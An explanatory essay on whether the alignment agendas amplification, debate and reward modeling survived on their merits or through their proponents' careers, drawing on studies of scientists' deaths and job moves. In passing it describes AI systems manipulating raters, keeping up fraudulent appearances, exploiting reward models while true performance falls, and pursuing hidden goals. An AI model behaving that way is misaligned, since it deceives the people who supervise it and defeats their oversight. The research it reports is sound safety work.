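# Whether AI alignment research agendas survive on their merits or through their proponents' careers

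## What was proposed in 2020, and who stood behind each proposal?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field tend to gather around agendas, which are lines of research with a stated goal and method that one or more people pursue over years. Many agendas have a proponent, a researcher who started or led the work and whom others publicly associate with it. Around 2020, three of the best-known agendas for training advanced AI safely were amplification, debate and reward modeling. By 2026, few people worked on amplification under that name, researchers were still studying debate, and reward modeling had become ordinary industrial practice. It is hard to say how much the ideas themselves explain these different outcomes, partly because a handful of people wrote the founding papers of all three.

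### The problem of supervision

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard that scoring is. In the easiest cases, such as labeling a picture, a person can demonstrate the right behavior and the model can copy it. In harder cases, the person cannot do the task but can recognize success. Few people could work a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it did one. In the hardest cases, the person cannot judge the result even after seeing it, because the behavior is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

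In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some such tasks, such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". The usual workaround is to score something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. But they warned that a system that learns to maximize this score may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

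Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate paper, told the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2026 that supervision gets harder as models get stronger. He said the reassuring evidence so far comes from training models that are still below human level in many ways. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided.

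### Three ways to judge a report

Suppose a model studies a hundred-page design for a chemical plant and writes a long report concluding that the plant is safe to build. The supervisor who must grade the report has one day and no engineering training.

Under amplification, the supervisor splits the question up, asks several copies of the current model whether the pressure calculations hold, whether the relief valves are large enough and so on, and combines the answers into a verdict. Christiano and colleagues wrote Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for this composite of a human H and copies of a model X. Developers then train X to predict the composite's answers, which makes X a better assistant and so improves the next composite. The cycle repeats, which is why the method's longer name is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Nobody has to read the whole design, since each copy can work on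 a smaller piece of it. The method depends on the supervisor finding pieces that together settle the question.

In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides for the supervisor. One argues that the report is wrong and points to a particular valve, and the other responds. They continue until the dispute has narrowed to a statement that the supervisor can check. The supervisor picks a winner, and training rewards winning. A debate can stay short because it follows only one line of argument to its end. Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

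In reward modeling, the supervisor rates many samples of the model's work, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and the first model learns by trial and error to score well with the second. The widely deployed form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward modeling alone does little for the plant report, because the ratings are only as good as the supervisor's grasp of engineering. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a recursive version, in which systems from earlier rounds help the supervisor rate the next system by doing narrower jobs, such as summarizing the report and checking its calculations. They assumed that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

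These methods are closely related in theory. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. Both groups also analyzed their methods using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the method can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent may then raise any objection y, the question becomes whether some x survives every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which covers still harder problems. With polynomially many turns, debate between perfect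 players reaches PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Amplification reaches the same class through recursion, and each further level of recursive reward modeling adds another alternation of "some" and "every". Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and uses an algorithm as the judge.

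The methods differed more in their experiments than in their theory. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but they conceded that this did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. Irving and colleagues had two agents argue over images of handwritten digits, with a weak classifier that saw only a few pixels as the judge. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but this experiment also had no human judge.

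Reward modeling was further along, because researchers had already trained models on people's judgments at low cost. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36, or five hours' work at the US minimum wage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the technique to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They needed only 5,000 human comparisons to give a model's writing a cheerful or descriptive style. With 60,000 comparisons, their summarizing models produced summaries that the labelers rated highly, but the models copied whole sentences from the source and may have exploited the labelers' simple rules of thumb. Games had already exposed the method's known weakness. Leike and colleagues reproduced a graph from *Reward learning from human preferences and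 demonstrations in Atari* (2018) in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score fell sharply. All of this work tested the plain version on tasks that people could judge for themselves, while the recursive version, which was aimed at the plant report, was still a proposal.

### Hubinger's comparison

On May 29, 2020, Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He thought that earlier writing had concentrated on single proposals and on whether the training goal was right, and had neglected what a model might actually learn. He judged every proposal by four criteria:

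- **Outer alignment:** would people like a model that really did optimize for the training goal?
- **Inner alignment:** does training produce a model that actually pursues that goal?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the training without throwing the lead away?
- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

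Inner alignment is the least intuitive of these. In an interview from the same year, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger gave the example of a model that learns to solve mazes. It may plan its way to the end of every training maze while pursuing some other goal that happens to coincide with reaching the end, and nobody finds out until the mazes change. The two kinds of competitiveness are included because doing nothing would pass a test of safety alone, but would not reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.

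The eleven proposals combine a few elements in different ways. Besides the three methods already described, Hubinger drew on interpretability tools (he called them transparency tools) for inspecting a model's internal workings. He also used relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically and training pushes that estimate down. Some proposals also limit what people use the system for.

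| Proposal | Main training method | Check on the model | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Trial and error in settings that reward cooperation | Interpretability tools, adversarial training | None |
| 2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Amplification | Interpretability tools and adversarial attacks, at intervals | None |
| 3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Amplification | Adversarial training | None |
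| 4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Amplification, with approval replacing imitation | Adversarial training | None |
| 5. Microscope AI | Predicting data | Interpretability tools | People learn from the model's internals and decide for themselves |
| 6. STEM AI | Solving technical problems | Interpretability tools | Science, engineering and mathematics only |
| 7. Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools | Reward modeling | Interpretability tools | One narrow domain |
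| 8. Recursive reward modeling + relaxed adversarial training | Reward modeling inside amplification | Adversarial training | None |
| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Debate | Interpretability tools, which the debaters use on each other | None |
| 10. Amplification with auxiliary RL objective + relaxed adversarial training | Amplification plus reinforcement learning (RL) | Adversarial training | None |
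| 11. Amplification alongside RL + relaxed adversarial training | Amplification, next to an RL agent that developers later discard | Adversarial training | None |

Six of the eleven proposals build on amplification, counting recursive reward modeling, while only one is based on debate. Amplification is a loose framework that accommodates many training schemes, and that alone may explain the difference. But Hubinger was also comparing ideas from his own circle. He had interned with Christiano at OpenAI, told the Future of Life Institute that the experience had influenced his perspective, and thanked Christiano for comments on the paper.

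In 2020 there was little basis for ranking the agendas on merit. Hubinger named no winner and gave no scores, and he warned that he was describing his own versions of the proposals, which their proponents might not endorse. Most of his verdicts were conditional. He found the theoretical end point of imitative amplification, an enormous tree of people consulting one another, easier to reason about than that of recursive reward modeling, which also contains models whose goals are hard to predict. He left open whether honest arguments win in debate. He thought debate had the strongest theoretical reach, thanks to a newer version with cross-examination, but allowed that the advantage might be very small in practice.

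### The proponents and their shared papers

Amplification was Christiano's proposal. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He was just as central to the beginnings of RLHF. *Paul Christiano*, a profile on the site of METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit he once advised, credits him with leading the research behind the 2017 paper on human preferences.

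Irving proposed debate while working at OpenAI, but he has written that he left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019, before Hubinger's comparison appeared. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalled leading OpenAI's Reflection Team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

Leike, the lead author of the reward modeling agenda, was also at DeepMind in 2020. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) said Leike had worked there for four years on RLHF and recursive reward modeling before joining OpenAI in early 2021. He is less clearly an originator than the other two. He and his colleagues set out the research direction and its recursive form, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites a formal framework for preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012.

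Christiano, Leike and Irving had each published with the other two by the end of 2018, so the proponents did not form three separate camps. Christiano and Leike co-wrote the 2017 preferences paper, Leike and Irving co-wrote the 2018 Atari paper, and Irving and Christiano co-wrote the debate paper and the 2019 work on language models. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote all four of those papers and the amplification paper. He is absent only from the reward modeling agenda's author list, and Leike and colleagues thanked him, Christiano and Irving for detailed feedback on that agenda.

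This overlap makes it harder to explain an agenda's success or failure by its proponents' careers. Christiano had a stake in all three methods, so he could stop working on one without losing his standing in the field, and doing so would not by itself mean he thought it had failed.

### Merit, careers or usefulness

What became of the agendas might have depended on their merit, their proponents' careers, or their commercial usefulness. If merit decided, researchers tested the ideas, found some sounder than others, and worked on the ones that produced results. Careers could matter because an agenda survives institutionally as long as it has staff, money and publications, whether or not anyone has confirmed its central claim. A proponent who stays, hires and raises funds can supply all three, and when that person moves on to another job or interest, the work may stop with the question still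 open. Commercial usefulness could matter because companies pay for methods that improve their products, and they will keep staffing such a method even if it never solves the problem its proponents had in mind.

Usefulness counted as part of merit from the start. Two of Hubinger's four criteria concern cost and performance, and Leike and colleagues wanted their approach to be "economical", with no penalty in cost or performance for training a system safely. By those standards, a method that succeeds commercially has already shown some merit. Judging merit separately from usefulness requires defining it more narrowly, as whether the method lets people supervise work they could not otherwise check.

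## What evidence could separate merit from careers?

Researchers tend to stay with ideas they think are sound and leave ideas they think are flawed. An agenda's merit is therefore correlated with its proponents' careers, and the same history can support either explanation. Suppose a proponent leaves a laboratory and work on the agenda there stops within a year. The proponent may have left because they found a flaw, in which case the agenda failed on its merits. Or the idea may have been as good as ever, and the work stopped because nobody else wanted to lead it.

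Staying with an agenda is no easier to interpret, because someone who has begun to doubt it may still have good career reasons to continue. Researchers build their reputations in particular subjects and risk losing them if they move to others. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) found that scientists who worked on more topics did not earn more citations per paper. It also cited a study in which the impact of new research fell steeply as scientists moved further from their earlier work.

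The ideal experiment would move proponents between jobs at random and track what happened to the agendas they left behind. Nobody can run it, but four checks on the historical record can provide some of the same evidence.

### Four checks

The first check, the departure test, is whether an agenda continues at an institution after its proponent leaves. The second, outside uptake, is whether people with no working tie to the proponent adopt the agenda. The third is whether anyone published the reasons for leaving before the move, and the fourth is whether the agenda progressed on its main known obstacle. The expected result of each check differs depending on whether the agenda survives through merit, careers or commercial usefulness.

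| Check | If merit decides | If careers decide | If usefulness decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure test | Colleagues carry on with a sound agenda and drop a flawed one | Work stops at the old employer, and resumes at the new one if the proponent wants it to | The employer continues the work as long as it improves products |
| Outside uptake | Strangers test the idea and build on it | Most papers come from the proponent's co-authors, students and staff | Companies adopt the parts that pay and ignore the rest |
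| Reasons published before the move | The proponent or a critic describes a technical problem first | No technical objection appears, or one appears only after the new job begins | People cite cost, speed or customers |
| Progress on the main obstacle | People stay where the obstacle shrinks and leave where it does not | Staffing has little to do with progress | Staffing grows while the obstacle remains, because the product sells anyway |

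The departure test is most informative when a proponent changes employers but continues the same work. The proponent evidently still believes in the idea, so if the old employer drops it, the proponent's loss of faith cannot be the reason. The test is much less informative when the proponent changes subject too. It can also mislead if the whole team leaves with the proponent, because the agenda then ends at the old employer for lack of staff.

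Researchers' objections to their old work are better evidence if they published them before taking a new job, because afterwards they have a motive to rationalize the move by finding that work unpromising. Silence proves little, since employers restrict what their staff may publish and few people like to announce that their own idea has failed.

The obstacles for the last check are already known. Amplification requires that people can break hard real-world questions into pieces, debate requires that honest arguments win, and reward modeling requires that systems don't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But an agenda can't progress without people working on it, so an abandoned one will look stuck even if it was sound. A fairer measure is how much progress an agenda made while people were working on it.

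The checks are more convincing together. If a proponent publishes a technical objection to their own agenda, several years of work fail to resolve it, and the proponent then leaves, the agenda probably ended on its merits. If the work was advancing, nobody had published an objection, and it stopped when one person resigned, that person's career explains more of the outcome than merit does.

### When a star scientist dies

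Biomedical research offers something close to the missing experiment, because death removes leading scientists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Their average age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

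The economists needed to define each scientist's subfield by topic rather than by personal ties. They started with the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine then found other articles on the same topics by matching keywords, titles and abstracts, ignoring citations and co-authorship. This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 articles each at the time of the death. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 similar subfields around stars who were still alive, and gave each subfield a hypothetical date of death. They excluded the stars' own papers from the counts.

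Their model for the expected number of papers y in subfield i and year t is

E[y<sub>it</sub>] = exp(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>After<sub>it</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>After<sub>it</sub> × Treat<sub>i</sub> + f(Age<sub>it</sub>) + δ<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>).

"After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the real or hypothetical death, and "Treat" equals 1 only for subfields that actually lost their star. The last three terms control for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. β<sub>2</sub> then measures the effect of the death beyond any change in comparable subfields, and e<sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> − 1 converts it to a percentage.

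Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The non-collaborators' gain grew over time, and after five years it fully offset the collaborators' loss. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

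After the star's death, close collaborators published a fifth less on the subject. This decline is almost entirely a career effect, because the death did not make the ideas any less sound. So when a proponent's colleagues drop an alignment agenda after the proponent leaves, that alone is weak evidence against the agenda.

The newcomers' gain makes "survival" harder to define. They worked on the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature. Their work was also disproportionately influential, with the number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%. The topic survived, but the approach changed. Because an agenda includes both a goal and a method, the departure test has to track both. A laboratory that still studies how to supervise strong models but has switched methods is no longer pursuing the same agenda.

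If outsiders ignore an alignment agenda while its proponent is active, they have not necessarily judged it to be weak. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to block rivals, and concluded that the prospect of challenging a star was itself the deterrent. After a star died, fewer outsiders seem to have entered fields where the star's collaborators formed a tight-knit group or held positions that controlled funding and publication.

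Citations also depend on who promotes a paper. In *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) used a larger set of 720 scientists' deaths to study papers they had already published, whose content could no longer change. The study compared 27,147 papers by the scientists who died with 454,599 by scientists who were still alive. A death raised citations relative to the comparison group for up to ten years. The effect seemed due largely to supporters who commemorated the dead scientist, and it was strongest for papers that had attracted little attention before. A rising citation count can therefore reflect promotion by supporters, so measuring outside uptake requires checking who cites the work and how they use it.

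### When a star scientist moves

Job moves make a less clean experiment than deaths because scientists choose them, but they are closer to the case of alignment, whose proponents have mostly changed jobs. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, followed 9,483 elite life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved at least fifty miles to another academic institution between 1975 and 2004.

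To keep the new job from affecting the quality of the work, they looked only at what the scientists had produced before moving. They paired 10,249 of the movers' articles with articles by scientists who stayed put. Both articles in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had gathered citations at a similar rate up to the move. They did the same with 1,417 pairs of patents.

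After the move, academics at the old location cited the movers' earlier articles about as often as before. The change was +0.026 citations per article per year, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the new location, citations rose by 0.069 a year. But later patents at the old location cited the movers' patents 0.121 fewer times a year. That is a large drop, because those patents had collected only 0.37 citations there on average by the year before the move, and the decline showed no sign of stopping after ten years.

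Azoulay and colleagues suggested that academics can absorb an idea from the published paper, whereas companies may need to talk with the scientist to turn it into something they can sell. If so, the patents may be the better guide to alignment, because much alignment work happens inside companies. An agenda could fade at a company after its proponent leaves, even if no one there found a flaw in it.

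The data still reflect choices about who moves and when. Citations at the new location began to rise two years before the scientist arrived, which the economists took as strong evidence that institutions partly recruit people for their ideas. Patent citations at the old location began to fall almost four years before the departure, although this early decline was small and uncertain. A departure can therefore follow a loss of local interest as well as cause one. For an alignment agenda, it helps to know whether staff numbers and paper output were already declining before the proponent resigned.

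Jaffe (2012), in his *Comment on "The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space"*, called the design "about as clean a causal test as you can get". He was unconvinced by the economists' further suggestion that scientists move less than would be best for society. He also wanted to see the citation trends before the comparison group was subtracted, because a difference between two groups can hide what happened in each.

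### What uptake by strangers predicts

Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, applied a test very like the outside uptake check to 28,504 biomedical subfields. They mapped scientific collaboration, placing people who work together close together. For each subfield and year, they measured the average distance on this map between its papers and the papers that cited them. A short distance meant that a subfield's citations came from a narrow circle of researchers. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations had one of the most extreme two-year drops in the data and did not recover. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed.

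Subfields confined to a close group of researchers collapsed more often. Going from one standard deviation above the average distance to one below it raised the odds of collapse in a given year by 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). This held after adjusting for a subfield's size, growth, citations and retractions. The effect was larger than that of failing to spread to other research topics, which fits the idea that work by a close group may depend on assumptions that outsiders do not share. Subfields in which star scientists wrote a larger share of the papers were also more likely to collapse.

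Their leading example is Piero Anversa's research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. A 2002 paper from his group gathered citations very quickly, mostly from people and topics close to it. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's findings, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers. By contrast, an early paper on cancer immunotherapy was cited slowly at first but then widely, and work in the field won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

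Kang and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after their collapse. Because funding is part of institutional survival, an agenda may survive in that sense for years after most of its field has lost interest.

The result is a correlation, and it concerns how much attention ideas get more than whether they are true. In their February 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Kang and colleagues granted that small, dense networks may be crucial for starting risky projects, so a young agenda with few outside users has not failed the check. The studies are also not all independent of one another, because Pierre Azoulay co-wrote both studies of deaths and the study of moves, and Kang and colleagues reused the subfields from the 2019 work.

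### How alignment research differs from medicine

The most obvious difference between biomedicine and alignment is size. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and the economists could average over hundreds of deaths and thousands of moves. Alignment has three main agendas and a handful of departures, each with its own circumstances. A pattern that holds on average across 34,218 subfields may easily fail in any one of them, so the biomedical results are more useful for avoiding hasty conclusions about a departure than for predicting what follows it.

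Alignment also has few employers. Researchers who leave one of the large AI companies often go to another, or to one of a small number of nonprofits and government institutes, and end up working with former colleagues again. In the average biomedical subfield, the star's collaborators accounted for only about 11% of the papers, so researchers could study many outsiders. In alignment, the founders of amplification, debate and reward modeling wrote their early papers together, and people with no tie to any of them are harder to find. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that when researchers share techniques, assumptions, data and colleagues, their findings are more likely to agree, and their confidence grows even if the findings would not hold elsewhere.

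The type of employer matters too. The mobility study excluded scientists who left academia for industry, and Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin could not systematically identify company scientists among the authors they counted in their 2019 study of deaths. They also warned against applying their results to fields where collaboration is structured differently. Their method would be hard to copy for alignment because researchers publish much of their work on online forums, where no librarian assigns keywords and citations are patchy. For the third check, however, a researcher's reasons for abandoning an idea may be easier to find on forums than in medicine, because people post doubts there early and informally, with a date attached.

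### The shallow reviews

The broadest public data on who works on what come from a series of annual surveys that began in 2023. The third, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists each agenda's recent publications and some of the people involved, and often its funders, critics and a guess at the number of full-time staff. To compile it, the reviewers processed every alignment preprint, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter, and arranged about 800 links. The 2024 edition also kept a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, which is close to a record of institutional survival.

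In the 2025 edition, debate has its own entry with six outputs, and no entry is named amplification. The methods in everyday use that developed from reward modeling fall under "iterative alignment", the reviewers' term for adjusting a model by optimizing its output. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff do this work "in some sense", in the post-training teams that refine models at most large laboratories. The estimate for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, was 10 to 50.

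These entries depend heavily on labels. Google DeepMind's safety teams include one for "amplified oversight", so the word is still in use even though the entry is gone. Five of the twelve papers under another heading, about using existing models to align later ones, have "debate" in their titles, so a count of six depends on where the reviewers filed papers. In 2024 the reviewers conceded that an agenda "is an odd unit", because one agenda can span several teams and one team can pursue several agendas.

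A missing entry may also be an oversight. The reviewers do not claim to be specialists in most of the agendas, and they spent only about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. One researcher pointed out that the 2024 edition had dropped his agenda although he was still working on it, and the reviewers put it back.

The staffing figures are rough guesses. In 2024 the reviewers put one small research group at 1 to 10 people, and its leader replied that the true average for the year was two. A group could lose most of its members and stay within that range. The figure of more than 500 covers whole post-training teams and does not separate people who work on safety from those who improve the product.

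Publication counts can't replace staff counts either. The two entries on iterative alignment during and after a model's initial training together list 18 outputs, while sparse coding, a technique for interpreting models, has 44. The reviewers use only public information, and companies have less reason to publish routine product work than researchers have to publish experiments.

Some entries also contain errors. One reader reported that in the 2025 edition, the three outputs listed for his own group had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not seem to exist. He suspected a language model had made them up and could not tell how many other sections had the same problem. The reviewers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had noted where they used language models. Readers can check an entry by opening the papers it links to.

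The departure test is also hard to apply because an "agenda" can mean either a team or the idea it pursued. The 2024 edition listed OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, among the active agendas. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and that its leaders, including Leike, had left. One of the reviewers answered that the agenda was alive in other parts of the community and that related work seemed to continue elsewhere in OpenAI. Both could be right, since the reader's objection concerned only the team.

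The 2025 figures are also about a year old, and the reviewers have said they may update the survey continuously. The reviews are reliable enough to show that post-training employs far more people than a specialized agenda such as unlearning, because moderate errors wouldn't account for such a large difference. But they aren't precise enough to show whether a small agenda gained or lost two people when its proponent left. Finding that out requires comparing author lists from before and after the departure and reading what the researchers wrote at the time.

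## Why did amplification fade?

Paul Christiano, amplification's proponent, left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. By December he was publishing on a different problem. He gave technical reasons for moving on, some of which date from before he left OpenAI, so the job change may not be the only reason the agenda faded.

### A small question tree

To show how the method might work, Christiano and colleagues used a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained on people's snap judgments would inherit their mistakes, and a model trained on how real systems turn out would have to wait ten years for each new result. Amplification breaks the question up instead. A shortened version of their example has seven questions:

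- Which transit design is better?
  - Which design is more useful?
    - How many passengers could each one carry through the main bottlenecks?
    - How often would each one be late or out of service?
  - Which design costs less?
    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How do these designs differ from those projects?

At first the model X answers at random, so suppose the person H can answer only the four questions at the bottom. X learns to copy those answers. In the second round, H asks X the two bottom questions about cost and uses the answers to judge which design costs less, then does the same for usefulness. X learns to make these judgments directly. In the third round, H asks X which design is more useful and which costs less, then decides which is better.

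H makes value judgments along the way, such as how to weigh a saving now against one in twenty years. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so X has to learn H's values from how H combines the pieces. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing board games, improves through a similar cycle, but the rules of the game determine who won.

The method is attractive because the tree grows so fast. If H splits every question into k parts, a tree n levels deep has k<sup>n</sup> questions at the bottom. With k = 2 and n = 20, that is more than a million, although H never does more than one step at a time. To save H even more work, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and that model produced most of the training data.

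For the result to be capable and safe, people must be able to coordinate several copies of X to do better than one. Christiano and colleagues called this the key assumption and thought it modest. If ten copies together did only 10% better than one, X would still have something to learn from. Mistakes must also not accumulate from the bottom of the tree to the top, and X must keep the good intentions of the team it imitates. Christiano hoped that the process could start from a well-meaning person, and that in every round a team of the best models so far could oversee the training of a slightly better one. In the preface to his 2018 posts on amplification, he described this as a research program and not yet a worked-out solution.

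### Early experiments

In one of the 2018 experiments, which used a hand-written program in place of H, X had to work out where an item ends up after many rounds of the same reshuffling. The program split a question about sixteen rounds into two steps, first finding where the item would be after eight rounds, then where it would be after eight more. Depending on the task, the program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 steps, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. So, at least for puzzles, a model can learn from relatively few demonstrations of a good way to split questions, but someone has to find that way first.

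Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied whether people can do this, using human participants in place of models. It called the idea factored cognition, in which a group solves a hard problem although each member sees only a small part of it. In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought said one of its aims that year was to reach the point where it could gather substantial evidence on whether this was feasible. It also switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, which is closer to a supervisor's job.

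Ought (2020) reported an experiment in which experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and, for each review, wrote a claim that was very likely true or very likely false. They supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step in its tree. The analysis covered 49 trees, with at least four judges for each step.

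Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and under another rule accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought also could not show that trees with subclaims did better than trees with quotations alone. This matters because amplification depends on using deeper trees to settle harder questions.

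Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. Quotations that called a film's characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that it featured a group of high-school activists. Anyone who read the whole review would have realized the characters were older, but the clues were too scattered for a short quotation to convey. Ought suggested larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but had not yet tried them. It later concentrated on Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarizing research papers.

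This was a small exploratory experiment, so it is only weak evidence against amplification. Ought also doesn't count as outside uptake, because Christiano sat on its board, as Filan mentioned when interviewing him in 2021. EleutherAI, an open research collective, is a better example of outside uptake. It split arithmetic problems into steps so that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do calculations it otherwise couldn't. But this was another toy task that people already knew how to split up well.

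In the most ambitious test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries at different levels, but they judged each one only against the text it directly summarized, so they never had to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

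For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average.

Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of amplification. It tested whether splitting works on a realistic task, but left out the last step of the cycle, in which a model learns to go straight from the book to the summary. Errors in the lower-level summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones, and training on whole trees did no better than training on the first small part of each. Context also went missing, as it had in Ought's film reviews. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model, which had seen only that passage, reported a proposal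 of marriage. Wu and colleagues worried even more about themes that develop through many small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to be included in a chapter summary.

Christiano and Jan Leike had managed the project together, but by the time the paper appeared in September 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI while Leike stayed. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the same experiment could count as recursive reward modeling, which was Leike's own agenda. OpenAI could therefore continue in this direction without calling it amplification. The task also became less relevant because later models can read an entire novel at once, without anyone dividing it into sections.

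### Yudkowsky's objections

The most detailed criticism of amplification predates all of these results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in March 2018 and later published it with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018).

One of his objections was that a group of well-meaning agents need not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagined agents who each work for a single day, long enough to learn some algebra, and asked how they could invent an advanced optimization method that requires calculus. Perhaps they could follow rules that none of them understood. But then the group would resemble the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following instructions. That person cannot influence what the sentences say, and the agents' good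 intentions likewise could not influence a plan that none of them understood.

Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that didn't do this, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimization together. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can break up cognitive work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Ought and OpenAI later ran roughly similar experiments, but the results were too mixed to settle it.

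Yudkowsky also doubted the training step. He liked the idea of imitating people, since a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But a model able to make a perfect copy would already be extremely powerful, and someone would have to align that model first. An imperfect copy might pass every test people can devise and still do harm they cannot see. For example, people can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but they would find it much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send phone signals.

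Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine the model's reasoning, and to search in advance for situations in which the model would behave badly. He thought both problems were hard, and wrote that if Yudkowsky could show either was impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." He and Yudkowsky also agreed that the extra computation was a problem. One scheme they had discussed for catching unfaithful copies involved training a million copies, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

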